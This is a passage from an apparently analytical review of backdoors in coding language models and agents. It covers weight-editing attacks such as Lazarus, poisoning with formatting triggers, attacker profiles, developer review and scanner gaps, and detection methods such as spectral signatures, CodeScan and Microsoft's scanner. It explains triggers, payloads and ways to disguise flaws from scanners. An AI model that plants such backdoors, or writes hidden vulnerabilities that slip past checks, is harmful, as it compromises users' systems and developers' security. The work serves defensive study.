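The edit needed few examples. On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work, an edit using seven neurons and 23 example sessions had a success rate of 98.8%. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, an edit using six neurons and 23 examples succeeded 51.0% of the time, and using about 2,400 examples raised this to 83.7%. The payload never appeared in sessions without the trigger, including 2,169 in one Nemotron test. The method also worked on Gemma-4-31B.

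These results come from a version of Lazarus that involves a little training. The researchers can also calculate the new weights directly, with no training, but that version sometimes badly disrupted the model's normal predictions. In one test on Nemotron, the KL divergence from the original model was 2.82. Training only the edited neurons for a few hundred steps reduced it to 0.0022. "No retraining" is therefore accurate only for the version that calculates the weights directly.

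The success rates also can't be compared with Kerkoporta's. Zeng and colleagues took recorded sessions, supplied the earlier tokens of the payload, and checked whether the model predicted each next token. Syros and colleagues let the agent run and counted a success only if the command took effect. In most of the Lazarus tests, the payload was a harmless command that printed a short message. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that tests in which triggered models act freely are still needed.

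Differences between harnesses are a bigger obstacle for Lazarus than for Kerkoporta, because each edited neuron produces a specific token and different harnesses require different tokens around the same command. Qwen3.6-27B, with a single edit meant to work across formats, predicted the complete action 74.8% of the time in one harness included in the training examples, 26.2% in another, and 40.0% in a harness left out of them.

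The edited models remained capable. The original Qwen3.6-27B solved 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and each of two edited versions solved 37. With one attempt per task, the four-task difference could be due to chance.

To use Lazarus, an attacker must be able to change the model's stored weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft warns an intruder could gain this access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, but has seen no attackers using the technique. Anyone who can compare the file with the original can easily spot the edit, because it makes large changes to a few neurons and none elsewhere.

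### The cheap demonstrations

Kerkoporta required a team of specialists but only modest hardware. The poisoned fine-tuning ran on one data-centre GPU, and the reinforcement learning ran on four. Several less formal demonstrations suggest that a basic backdoor takes far fewer resources.

*This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear backdoored an open model in about an hour for under $100. She used ten malicious training examples, and the model could run an attacker's code remotely, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026). The security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 on a backdoored model with seven billion parameters, according to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*. When the company ran it through a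 coding agent, the model behaved normally until a particular phrase made it steal credentials. Chaos Labs published its own account, *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*.

An earlier example, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, trained a model to behave as though its instructions contained an extra, hidden line. For a coding model, that line could be an instruction to add a malicious script to every web page it writes. The training took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one GPU.

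These prices, times and numbers of examples show that planting a backdoor is within one person's means, but they don't measure how often the backdoor works on unfamiliar projects, how often it misfires, or how much ability the model loses. Those measurements matter because, as Kerkoporta's results show, a backdoor can work in the one setting its author used for a demonstration and fail everywhere else. The prices also exclude the work of persuading strangers to use the model.

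Some claims made alongside these demonstrations are too strong. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, describes a backdoor triggered by the codebase a file comes from instead of by a fixed phrase. This trigger is worrying because the victim supplies it by working on the project. But AISLE also cites a working backdoor planted with about 20 poisoned examples out of 450,000. In the code-summarisation experiments that match this description, the attack mostly failed with that few poisoned examples.

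Attackers may need less expertise than the cost figures alone suggest. Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, discovered the central idea of Lazarus by itself in February 2026. They spent the following months developing and testing it. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook asked two AI agents to backdoor models that read images and text. The agents chose the edits themselves, and each backdoor cost under $30. Those models had at most four billion parameters and did not write code or run commands, so backdooring a capable coding agent might be harder.

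### Who could do this

An anonymous uploader has the easiest access but the least control. Many people already run altered models from strangers. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye et al.) counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has changed the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Because the weights of every abliterated model differ from the original's, a difference alone gives users no reason to suspect a backdoor.

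Many of those downloads probably have nothing to do with coding agents, and a backdoor that issues tool calls does nothing in a chat window. The uploader also cannot choose who runs the model or in which harness, so the attack suits a thief who will take anyone's credentials but is a poor way to reach one particular company. Even for the thief, the chat-template attack of Fogel and colleagues is simpler, because it spreads through the same kind of download and needs no training. However, a backdoor in the weights survives when the user replaces the template.

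An insider at a model developer has much less anonymity but could do far more damage. Customers of a hosted model can't inspect its weights, and one edit would reach all of them. The insider could still target one company by choosing a trigger found mainly on that company's machines, such as the folder path that Hu and colleagues used. Lazarus suits this attacker better than Kerkoporta because an insider might find it easier to hide a change to a few neurons than a whole training job. The insider would have to make the edit late, because further training or a fresh copy of the weights could remove it.

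It is unknown how well Lazarus would work on the largest commercial models. Zeng and colleagues tested models with up to 31 billion parameters, all of them dense, which means that every token passes through the same neurons. Many larger models instead divide neurons into many separate groups and send each token through only a few of them, and the attacker would have to account for this difference.

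An outside intruder could make the same edit after breaking into a developer's storage. Taking over the account a trusted organisation uses to publish its models might be easier, and the poisoned file would then carry that organisation's name. But someone who has broken into a company's systems can often steal data or install malware directly. Editing the model makes most sense when the intruder can reach the stored weights but not the machines where agents run, or wants access that lasts after the company finds the original break-in.

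A state could use any of these routes, and it has the resources to recruit an employee or wait years for a result. Banerjee illustrates the motive with a scenario set in late 2028, in which AI writes about 95% of new code at the top US technology companies. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence has spent billions finding and planting flaws in one system at a time, and coding agents offer a way to reach many systems at once. This is not evidence that any state has tried it.

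The most useful payload for such a state is probably a subtle vulnerability, which could spread into finished products and look like an honest mistake. Kerkoporta and Lazarus both used fixed commands, which are easier to teach but leave a record in the harness's logs. In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, which Syros and colleagues cite, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write vulnerable code when its prompt contained a certain year. A state would have the harder task of training a model to add flaws to large, unfamiliar programs and get them past the people and tools that review the code.

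## Whether the trigger appears and the output does harm

A backdoored model does harm only if its trigger appears in someone's work and the payload passes any checks that follow. Attack success rates measure neither step, so evidence on both must come from other sources.

### Who supplies the trigger

An attacker can put the trigger somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page, a support ticket or a file in a shared project. Its position seems to matter little. When Hu and colleagues moved their trigger, a rare string, from a pasted ticket or log excerpt to a random place in the user's request, the largest model's average Pass@32 rose only from 10.5% to 12.5%.

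Getting the right agent to read the trigger is harder. In one set of Kerkoporta runs, the agent usually came across the trigger, but the researchers had put it in the project where the agent was working. An attacker who posts a trigger on the open web can't choose whose agent opens the page. An attacker who can edit a company's tickets or code can also try prompt injection, which doesn't need a backdoor.

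The trigger can come from the victim's own files, such as a folder path that contains a company's name, but the attacker then cannot choose when it appears.

A date or a setting can also act as the trigger, as with the chosen year in SilentCall and the Claude Code tool in one version of Kerkoporta. If the harness tells the model the date, a date trigger evades any test that uses an earlier date. Once the date arrives, every session contains the trigger, and many people may notice the burst of activity at once. The tool is more useful as a second condition, because it limits a trigger that would otherwise work everywhere.

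### Rare triggers and common ones

A backdoor with a rare trigger is unlikely to activate by accident, but it may never activate at all. If a company tests a model on 1,000 ordinary tasks and the trigger occurs in one task in 100,000, the chance that the test includes it is about 1%. If the trigger occurs in one task in 100, the test will almost certainly include it, although the testers still have to recognise the payload.

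Common triggers give the attacker more victims, but they also give more people a chance to report something odd. Using a company's folder path as the trigger is a compromise, because outside testers are unlikely to find the backdoor but the company's own security team could see the same strange command repeatedly.

Some triggers appear only where the payload would fit. In a 2023 experiment, the word "subprocess" triggered a flaw in code that runs other programs. Such triggers avoid wasted activations, but they make the backdoored model look like one that is bad at a particular task, and a tester who checks that task will find the flaw without knowing about any trigger.

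### Poison with Style: formatting as a trigger

*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses code formatting as the trigger. Many programmers run a formatter, a program that rearranges spacing and line breaks by fixed rules without changing what the code does. The researchers trained models to write vulnerable code when the surrounding Python file followed the default rules of a formatter called Yapf. The attacker uploads the finished model and never alters a developer's prompts.

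Ordinary models showed little sensitivity to formatting, so the training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to recognise and continue five popular styles from about 100,000 real files. In the second, it trained on equal numbers of Yapf-formatted files with vulnerable answers and unformatted files with secure ones. This stage used between 13,638 and 32,706 examples, depending on the vulnerability. The model also learned to begin each answer with a line indicating whether the input had the trigger style. The researchers assumed that developers would see only the code after this line, but anyone reading the raw output would see the line too.

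The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, with a separate poisoned copy for each of five vulnerabilities. The first four columns below come from real files chosen because their tasks suited the vulnerability, and the last from 1,000 random real files.

| Vulnerability | Poisoned, with trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Clean, with trigger | Clean, no trigger | Poisoned, with trigger, random files |
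|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchecked input | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 46.8% |
| Access to files outside the intended folder | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 5.2% | 29.8% |
| Running a user's text as a system command | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.8% |
| Letting a user put scripts in a web page | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 83.2% |
| Letting a user alter a database query | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

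The 95% success rate in the paper's abstract is for one vulnerability, unchecked input, on generated files similar to the training data. Across all five vulnerabilities, success on those files ranged from 67.2% to 94.9%. Success was usually lower on real files and lower still on random ones, probably because many of them had no natural place for the flaw.

The 83.2% success rate on random files overstates how useful the attack would be. The flaw lets an attacker put scripts in a web page, so it requires code that builds web pages, which most random Python files presumably don't contain. The model was probably writing web code where it didn't belong, and a developer would likely notice. The researchers counted a success whenever CodeQL, a program that searches code for vulnerabilities, found the intended flaw, whether or not the function worked as intended.

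The attack also worked on other models. Its success rate on generated files ranged from 71.7% to 95.4% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and from 27.5% to 82.5% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Asking the main model to write secure code made almost no difference.

False-trigger rates on the relevant real files were at most 8.3 percentage points above the clean model's. But the trigger-free files had no consistent formatting, so these rates don't show what would happen in a project that uses a different formatter. There is some reason to expect false triggers there, because a smaller poisoned model still wrote code with unchecked input about 91% of the time, down from 97%, after the researchers changed a few of Yapf's settings. This tolerance helps the attacker reach projects that have customised Yapf, but it may also make the backdoor respond to other styles that resemble Yapf's.

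The poisoned models also lost more ability than the abstract suggests. For the model trained to leave input unchecked, the abstract reports a drop of less than 5% on two standard programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, but that model's scores fell from 85.4% to 80.0% on HumanEval and from 90.5% to 83.6% on MBPP. Across all five poisoned models, scores fell by 2.5 to 11.6 percentage points on HumanEval and 6.1 to 9.8 on MBPP. A developer choosing between models by their scores might therefore reject the poisoned one.

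Whether developers' formatting would activate the backdoor in practice depends mainly on how many use Yapf, which the paper doesn't establish. Tran and colleagues found that 68% of the leading Python repositories they examined enforce a style on contributions, but that figure covers every style. They also count more than 4.7 million users of formatting plugins in one popular editor, but that total includes users of another formatter, Black.

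An attacker could choose a different style. With Black as the trigger, success on generated files was still 84.6% to 88.5% for four of the five vulnerabilities. But the false-trigger rate for the system-command flaw rose from 24.4% to 48.4%, while the clean model's rate was 18.1%. An attacker targeting one company could instead look up its style in its public code. Because a formatter usually covers a whole project, the trigger would then be present in almost every request from that project, and the model would keep suggesting the same kind of flaw.

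### From a suggestion to an exploit

The developer has the first chance to reject vulnerable code. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 professional developers on three short programming tasks without telling them that the assistant was poisoned. Ten used an assistant that wrote whole snippets, ten used one that completed lines, and ten had no assistant. Depending on the flaw, 70% to 90% of those using the snippet assistant accepted the poisoned suggestion, compared with 30% to 40% of those using line completion. All four security specialists in the snippet group accepted at least one flaw.

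Those acceptance rates overstate the harm the backdoor added. Nine of the ten developers without an assistant wrote a vulnerable database query, as did nine of the ten who used the poisoned snippet writer. The backdoor made a bigger difference to the system-command flaw, which appeared in 70% of the programs written with the snippet writer and 20% of those written without help. The groups were small and the assistant is old, so the exact rates may not hold today.

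More recent evidence suggests that few developers look for security problems. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 385 people, including 241 professional developers, about editors that predict the next change and let the user accept it with one key. Although 81.1% had noticed security problems in the suggestions, only 12.3% said they explicitly checked for them, and 32.0% said they skimmed the suggestions or rarely examined them. The survey relied on self-reports, so it doesn't show how many flaws got through.

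Coding agents often submit changes as pull requests, which someone can review before merging them into the project. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 such requests to popular projects and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Agents alone reviewed another 22.7%, leaving about 16% with a recorded human review. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so the share reviewed by humans is probably higher.

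Review may do little to separate secure changes from insecure ones. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo et al., 2026) scanned 675 security-related pull requests from the same collection with Semgrep, which searches code for risky patterns, and found new problems in 104. Its figures for each agent imply that maintainers merged 51 of these (49%), compared with 53% of the requests without new problems.

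That gap is small for changes made solely for security. However, not every Semgrep warning is an exploitable flaw, and maintainers may have been right to ignore some of them. More than a third of the warnings concerned slow text-matching patterns, which at worst usually let an attacker stall a program.

Tests offer little protection, because most check only whether a program works, and code with a well-made payload still works. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, most of the working code from frontier agents failed the security tests.

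Security scanners such as Semgrep and CodeQL look for flaws directly, but they miss many. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared both tools with human judgements of 1,080 pieces of AI-written code, 39% of them insecure. Semgrep classified 65% of the samples correctly and CodeQL 61%. Combined with the number of samples each tool flagged, these figures imply that Semgrep caught about 56% of the insecure samples and CodeQL about 26%.

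Scanners are especially weak on flaws that depend on what a program is for. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that pattern-based tools can't detect missing checks on user permissions. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack called CodeBreaker and showed that attackers can also disguise vulnerable code from scanners.

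Whether a flaw is caught also depends on the scanner. Tran and colleagues counted only flaws that CodeQL could find as successes, so a company using CodeQL with the same settings would have received a warning each time. Another scanner, Meta's CodeShield, caught 74.1% of the system-command flaws in code from a smaller poisoned model, but none of the flaws involving unchecked input, file access or scripts in web pages.

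AI reviewers could fill some of these gaps. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) found that GitHub's automatic reviewer commented on typos and style but almost never flagged serious vulnerabilities in code known to contain them. Models have become much better at finding vulnerabilities since then, so this result is weak evidence about reviewers built on current models. It is more relevant to the agent-only reviews above, which date from about the same time.

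Merged code can still change before anyone exploits it. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed 182 projects for about a year and found that developers corrected agent-written code at a 46% higher rate than human-written code. The extra work was greater in projects that merged more changes without review. Some of those corrections would remove a planted flaw by chance, but developers have no reason to look for a flaw that causes no visible malfunction.

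The attacker also has to find the flaw and reach it. Nothing alerts the attacker when a developer accepts vulnerable code, so the attacker may have to probe many products or search public code. A flaw in an internal tool may be out of reach, but the same flaw on a public website may be easy for anyone to exploit, including criminals who know nothing about the backdoor. None of the acceptance or review studies measured how often attackers can find and reach the flaw, and this requirement could eliminate most of the remaining cases.

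### When an agent runs the command

A harmful command from an agent avoids almost all of these barriers. It can also contact the attacker's server, so the attacker learns that the backdoor worked and on which machine.

The remaining defences are controls between the agent and the terminal, such as a request for the user's approval or a block on unknown websites. These can stop the attack completely if they work, but approval requests offer little protection if the user approves every one. A command is also easier to recognise as an attack afterwards, because downloading and running a stranger's script is hard to explain as a programming mistake.

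### A worked example

To see how these steps combine, let *N* be the number of sessions in which people use the backdoored model, *t* the chance that a session contains the trigger, *s* the chance that the payload then appears, and *e* the chance that it escapes every check and does harm. If each session has one opportunity, the expected number of harmful events is

$$E = N \times t \times s \times e$$

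The success rates for the two commands in the next table are single-run averages from Hu and colleagues' largest models. All other inputs are illustrative assumptions, including that agents read a web page containing the rare string in one session in 100,000 and that the target company accounts for one session in 500.

| | Rare string, command | Company path, command | Company path, vulnerable code |
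|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sessions (*N*) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Trigger appears (*t*) | 0.001% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Payload appears (*s*) | 1.8% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| Escapes checks and does harm (*e*) | 50% | 50% | 0.35% |
| Expected harmful events (*E*) | 0.09 | 509 | 3.6 |

For vulnerable code, the 0.35% comes from assuming that developers accept 70% of the flaws, scanners miss half of those, reviewers merge half of what is left, and the attacker exploits 2% of the merged flaws. The success rate is the one used for the command, which is probably too high here because it is harder to teach a model to write vulnerable code.

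The harm from the rare string is limited mainly by how seldom it appears. Even if the backdoor worked every time, the expected number of harmful events would rise only from 0.09 to 5. With the backdoor unchanged, placing the string on a page that agents read in 1% of sessions would raise the number to 90.

For the company path, the trigger already appears in 2,000 sessions and works about half the time, so a better backdoor could at most double the damage. The checks matter far more, because reducing the chance of escaping them from 50% to 1% would cut the expected number of harmful commands from 509 to about 10.

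The formula also assumes that people keep using the model after a check catches it. Suppose instead that the company stops using it the first time this happens. With many triggered sessions, the expected number of harmful commands before then is

$$e + e^2 + e^3 + \dots = \frac{e}{1-e}$$

With *e* at 50%, the common trigger leads to one harmful command instead of 509. The rare string stays at about 0.09, because a second activation was unlikely anyway. The common trigger's advantage shrinks from more than 5,000-fold to about 11-fold. The real number of harmful commands probably lies between one and 509, since a user might block a strange command without suspecting the model. However, a single success may be enough to steal a company's credentials.

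Vulnerable code is less likely to end the attack in this way. A developer who finds an unsafe database query will probably fix it and carry on, because clean models and people make the same mistake. The estimate of 3.6 exploited flaws could therefore be more reliable than the estimate of 509 harmful commands, even though each flaw is much less likely to do damage than each command.

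## How well hidden triggers can be detected

The checks described so far act on the payload, after the trigger has appeared. A company would rather find a backdoor before anyone uses the model. Since testers don't know the trigger, they have to look for signs of it in the training data, the model's ordinary output or its weights.

### Why ordinary testing misses a trigger

Suppose the trigger is a string of three tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000. The number of possible strings is

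$$150{,}000^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{15}$$

At a million prompts a second, trying every string on the list would take about 107 years. The tester would also have to try each string in a task where the payload could appear, and repeat the test several times if the backdoor works only sometimes. Some triggers, such as a formatting style, are not fixed strings, so they would not be on the list.

Researchers can search for a hidden trigger in an image classifier by calculation, adjusting a small pattern step by step until it forces the classifier into one answer. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works poorly on language models. Tokens can't change gradually as pixels can, and the searcher doesn't know which output to aim for, so the search tends to oscillate instead of settling.

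Triggers are often less exact than the attacker intended, which helps testers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a trigger made of the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, where the first few letters might be enough. In some models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor. If one token were always enough, the search above would shrink from 3.4 quadrillion strings to 150,000 tokens. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words also activated backdoors. However, the payload in those backdoors was a harmful answer, and a model that gives harmful answers after many different words may just have become worse at refusing. Testers can't assume that a backdoor that runs one particular command would also respond to different words.

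### Searching the training data

A developer who trains a model can look for the poisoned examples instead of the trigger. The standard method, spectral signatures, uses the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each example. Poisoned examples share a trigger and a payload, and a model that has learned to connect the two tends to shift the representations of those examples in the same direction.

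The developer first trains a model on the suspect dataset and records the representation *R*(*x*ⱼ) of each example. Subtracting the average representation, R̄, leaves each example's difference from the norm. The developer then finds the direction *v* along which these differences vary most, and gives each example an outlier score:

$$\tau_j = \big((R(x_j) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Developers treat the highest-scoring examples as suspect. They usually discard 1.5 times as many examples as they believe are poisoned, then retrain on the rest. For code, researchers often use the ten strongest directions instead of one.

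The method depends on the poison causing much of the variation in the data. If a share ρ of the examples is shifted by a distance δ, the shift adds this much variance in its direction:

$$\rho(1-\rho)\,\delta^2$$

At a poison rate of 10%, the poison contributes a variance of 0.09δ². With 20 poisoned examples in 300,000, it contributes about 0.000067δ², or 1,350 times less. Ordinary differences between programs then contribute far more variance than the poison, so the strongest directions reflect those differences instead.

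Wang and colleagues tried the method on two of their code-summarisation datasets, one with 8 poisoned functions in 10,000 and the other with 20 in 300,000. By the usual rule, it flagged 12 functions in the first and 30 in the second, none of them poisoned. The calculation was also too slow to be practical on the larger dataset. Earlier studies had reported that over 90% of flagged examples were poisoned at a 1% poisoning rate. But Wang and colleagues' test was hard because it used only the strongest direction and let the method flag very few functions.

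Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested whether better settings would help. They varied the number of directions from 1 to 50, used two models to compute the representations, and discarded 10% or 15% of the data. They tried all 28 combinations against nine attacks on Python code summarisation. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. The table shows how often the attacks still worked after cleaning and retraining, with the usual settings and with the best ones found.

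| Trigger | Poison rate | Usual settings | Best settings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed code | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed code | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed code | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Code from a template | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Code from a template | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Code from a template | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Names adapted to the program | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Names adapted to the program | 5% | 0% | 0% |
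| Names adapted to the program | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The best settings made a large difference in four cases and almost none in a fifth. The paper reports an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points over six cases, but in one of those six the attack already failed with the usual settings. The average improvement over all nine cases is about 28 points.

The number of directions mattered most at the 1% poison rate. Attacks still succeeded 97.8% of the time on average when the researchers used one to three directions, but only 10.8% of the time when they used ten or more. This suggests that Wang and colleagues might have found some of their poisoned functions by using more directions, but their poison rates were at least 12 times lower, and neither group tested more directions at rates that low.

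Le and colleagues knew which examples were poisoned and could measure the attack after each attempt. Without that information, a real developer would struggle to choose the best settings. They recommend judging settings by the share of the remaining examples that are clean, which predicted the attack's success much better than the share of poison removed. But calculating either figure requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so the advice helps researchers more than it helps a developer with a suspect dataset.

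An unexpectedly high test score can be a rough sign of a high poison rate. If the test set comes from the same poisoned source as the training data, the model scores higher by reproducing the payload. This raised the summarisation score from 17.7 to about 26 at a 10% poison rate but barely changed it at 1%. A developer who sees an unexpectedly high score could therefore suspect heavy poisoning and use fewer directions.

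The results were worse on a more recent model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. At a 1% poison rate, using 50 directions instead of ten cut the success rate of the template trigger from 100% to 50% and that of the adapted names from 25% to 12.5%. The fixed trigger still worked every time. All these rates are multiples of 12.5%, so they may come from as few as eight test cases.

Spectral signatures require the training data and enough computing power to train on it more than once, so someone who downloads a finished model can't use them. Neither group tested them on poisoned pretraining data, recorded agent sessions or a model trained to write vulnerable code. All their attacks made the model repeat a single sentence, and that should be easier to detect than vulnerabilities that differ from program to program.

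### CodeScan: looking for the payload instead of the trigger

A user who has only the finished model can search for the payload. Yan and colleagues designed CodeScan to do this for vulnerable code, using an effect that an earlier scanner, BAIT, exploited in general language models. Because a model predicts each token from the ones before it, a poisoned model given the payload's first token will often write the rest even without the trigger. The user can therefore try every possible first token, which takes thousands of attempts instead of quadrillions.

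The tester begins by choosing a type of vulnerability and collecting 20 pieces of ordinary code, each cut off just before the model would normally write something secure. CodeScan then works through the vocabulary as follows:

1. It adds one candidate token to the end of all 20 prompts and lets the model continue each one for up to 60 tokens.
2. It removes comments, replaces names and values with placeholders, and groups the continuations line by line according to their structure.
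3. If many continuations share a structure, it reconstructs the most common version of that code.
4. It asks another language model, GPT-5 mini, whether the code contains the chosen vulnerability. If so, it flags the scanned model as poisoned.

In the second step, a group counts as dominant if it has more than five continuations and is at least twice as large as the next group. When no group meets that standard, CodeScan calculates the entropy of the group sizes, a measure of how evenly the continuations are spread. With *K* groups, and *p*ᵢ as the share of continuations in group *i*, the entropy is

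$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of *K* groups is highest, at log₂ *K*, when all the groups are the same size. Groups of 7, 6, 4 and 3 have 96% of the maximum entropy, which is above CodeScan's limit of 85%, so CodeScan stops following them. Groups of 9, 8, 1, 1 and 1 have 73% of the maximum, so CodeScan keeps the two largest and goes on to the next line.

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models. Of these, 111 had about seven billion parameters and came from the CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 families. The researchers had poisoned 84 of them and left 27 clean. The other six were larger backdoored models, with up to 34 billion parameters. The attacks were those of Schuster and colleagues, two from Aghakhani and colleagues, and CodeBreaker, which shares a lead author with CodeScan. Some versions had an explicit trigger, while in others the relevant coding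 task alone produced the payload. One of the three vulnerabilities let an attacker put scripts in a web page, another turned off a check on a website's identity, and the third opened a program to connections from any network.

The next table compares CodeScan with three alternatives on the smaller models. The counts of correct payloads are calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

| Method | Correct payload found (of 84) | False alarms on clean models | Average scan time |
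|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BAIT | 8 | 70.4% | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT, then the vulnerability check | 18 | 0% | 5.3 hours |
| Vulnerability check alone | 77 | 11.1% | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 81 | 7.4% | 1.0 hour |

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, though in three of them it recovered the wrong code. Its false-alarm rate of 7.4% is less certain, because it may represent only two of the 27 clean models. If so, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

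BAIT did badly because it looks for identical text, and ordinary code is repetitive. After the word "month", for example, a clean model may list the months every time. The vulnerability check alone did nearly as well as CodeScan, but when its search ran out of time, the researchers let it use the payload's true first token. Grouping the code by structure therefore mainly reduces the computation the search needs, while much of the accuracy comes from a language model that recognises vulnerable code.

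Language models have quickly become better at finding disguised vulnerabilities. CodeBreaker used GPT-4 to disguise vulnerabilities from security scanners and from GPT-4 itself. On 300 samples made this way, GPT-4 found the flaw in 36% of those disguised from scanners and 12% of those disguised from itself. GPT-5 mini found it in 94.7% of each group. All the samples were vulnerable, so the test didn't measure how often either model flags safe code.

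In a separate test, Yan and colleagues varied the poison rate in an 80,000-example dataset from about 0.2% to 5%. CodeScan could recover the payload even when the attack did not yet work reliably. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one model and one vulnerability, and the researchers supplied the correct first token. Even the lowest rate meant well over a hundred poisoned examples, more than some of the fine-tuning attacks described earlier needed. In a model trained with three different payloads for the same vulnerability, CodeScan missed one, which rarely appeared even when the trigger was present. Finding the other two was enough to identify the model as backdoored.

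A CodeScan user doesn't need the weights, the training data or the trigger, but does need to guess the type of vulnerability. The researchers successfully tried two more types, but many remain untested. The user also has to make the model continue from a chosen token, which is simple with a code completer but may not be possible through a chat service. Yan and colleagues suggest that CodeScan could extend to agents and to backdoors made by editing weights, but they tested it on code completers that learned backdoors from poisoned examples. An agent's harmful tool call might be easier to recognise than a subtle vulnerability, but the tester would need prompts that stop where the agent could make that call.

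### Microsoft's scanner for open models

Someone who has the weights can also observe what happens inside the model as it processes text. Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, uses three signs of a backdoor to try to reconstruct the trigger without information about the payload.

One sign of a hidden trigger is a change in how the model processes the prompt. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on each other and very little on the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes more predictable. A request for a poem normally has many possible answers, but after the trigger almost all the probability goes to the payload.

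The model may also have memorised some of its poisoned examples. When Microsoft gave backdoored models only the special markers that normally open a chat, the models often produced fragments of the poisoned data, sometimes including the trigger. These fragments give the scanner a short list of strings to try. The last sign is the tolerance for inexact triggers described earlier, so the scanner can succeed with only part of the trigger.

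The scanner collects memorised text, picks out suspicious strings, scores them against these signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It only has to run the model, with no further training. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and backdoored, including some fine-tuned with LoRA. The announcement describes the scanner as effective with a low false-positive rate, but gives no figures for detection or false positives, so the scanner is hard to compare with CodeScan.

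Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response. Triggers that lead to varied output, such as insecure code written to fit each program, are harder to reconstruct, although the company reports promising early results. The scanner should therefore work better on the fixed commands used in most attacks on coding agents than on planted vulnerabilities, which are CodeScan's focus. But Microsoft doesn't mention any tests on agents that issue tool calls in its announcement.

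*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also tested whether a backdoored model's output reveals its poisoned data. It used a model whose backdoor responded to messages expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text, a question about a book title, would not have activated it.

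This test covered only the scanner's starting point, and the researchers were promoting a method of their own, but the result still points to a likely weakness. A fixed string appears in every poisoned example, which makes it easier for the model to memorise. A trigger based on a topic or a style varies between examples, so there may be no single string for the scanner to recover. The formatting trigger of Tran and colleagues is of this kind, and so, to some extent, is a company name that can appear in any folder path.

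The internal signs can be very clear once the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the models' internal activity into simpler components, some of which distinguished triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly. But the components that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response. The researchers also chose the components by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which a tester facing an unknown backdoor can't do.

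### Comparing a model with the original

Some backdoors leave marks in the stored weights, so a tester may be able to detect them without running the model. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* reported that AI agents could find the edits made by Lazarus, which rewrites a few dormant neurons. Zeng and colleagues had an agent build a detector that examines a model without seeing the original version. In their test, it flagged 91.4% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the unedited ones.

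How useful those rates are depends on how common backdoors are. If a share *b* of models is backdoored, and the detector flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of clean models, the chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

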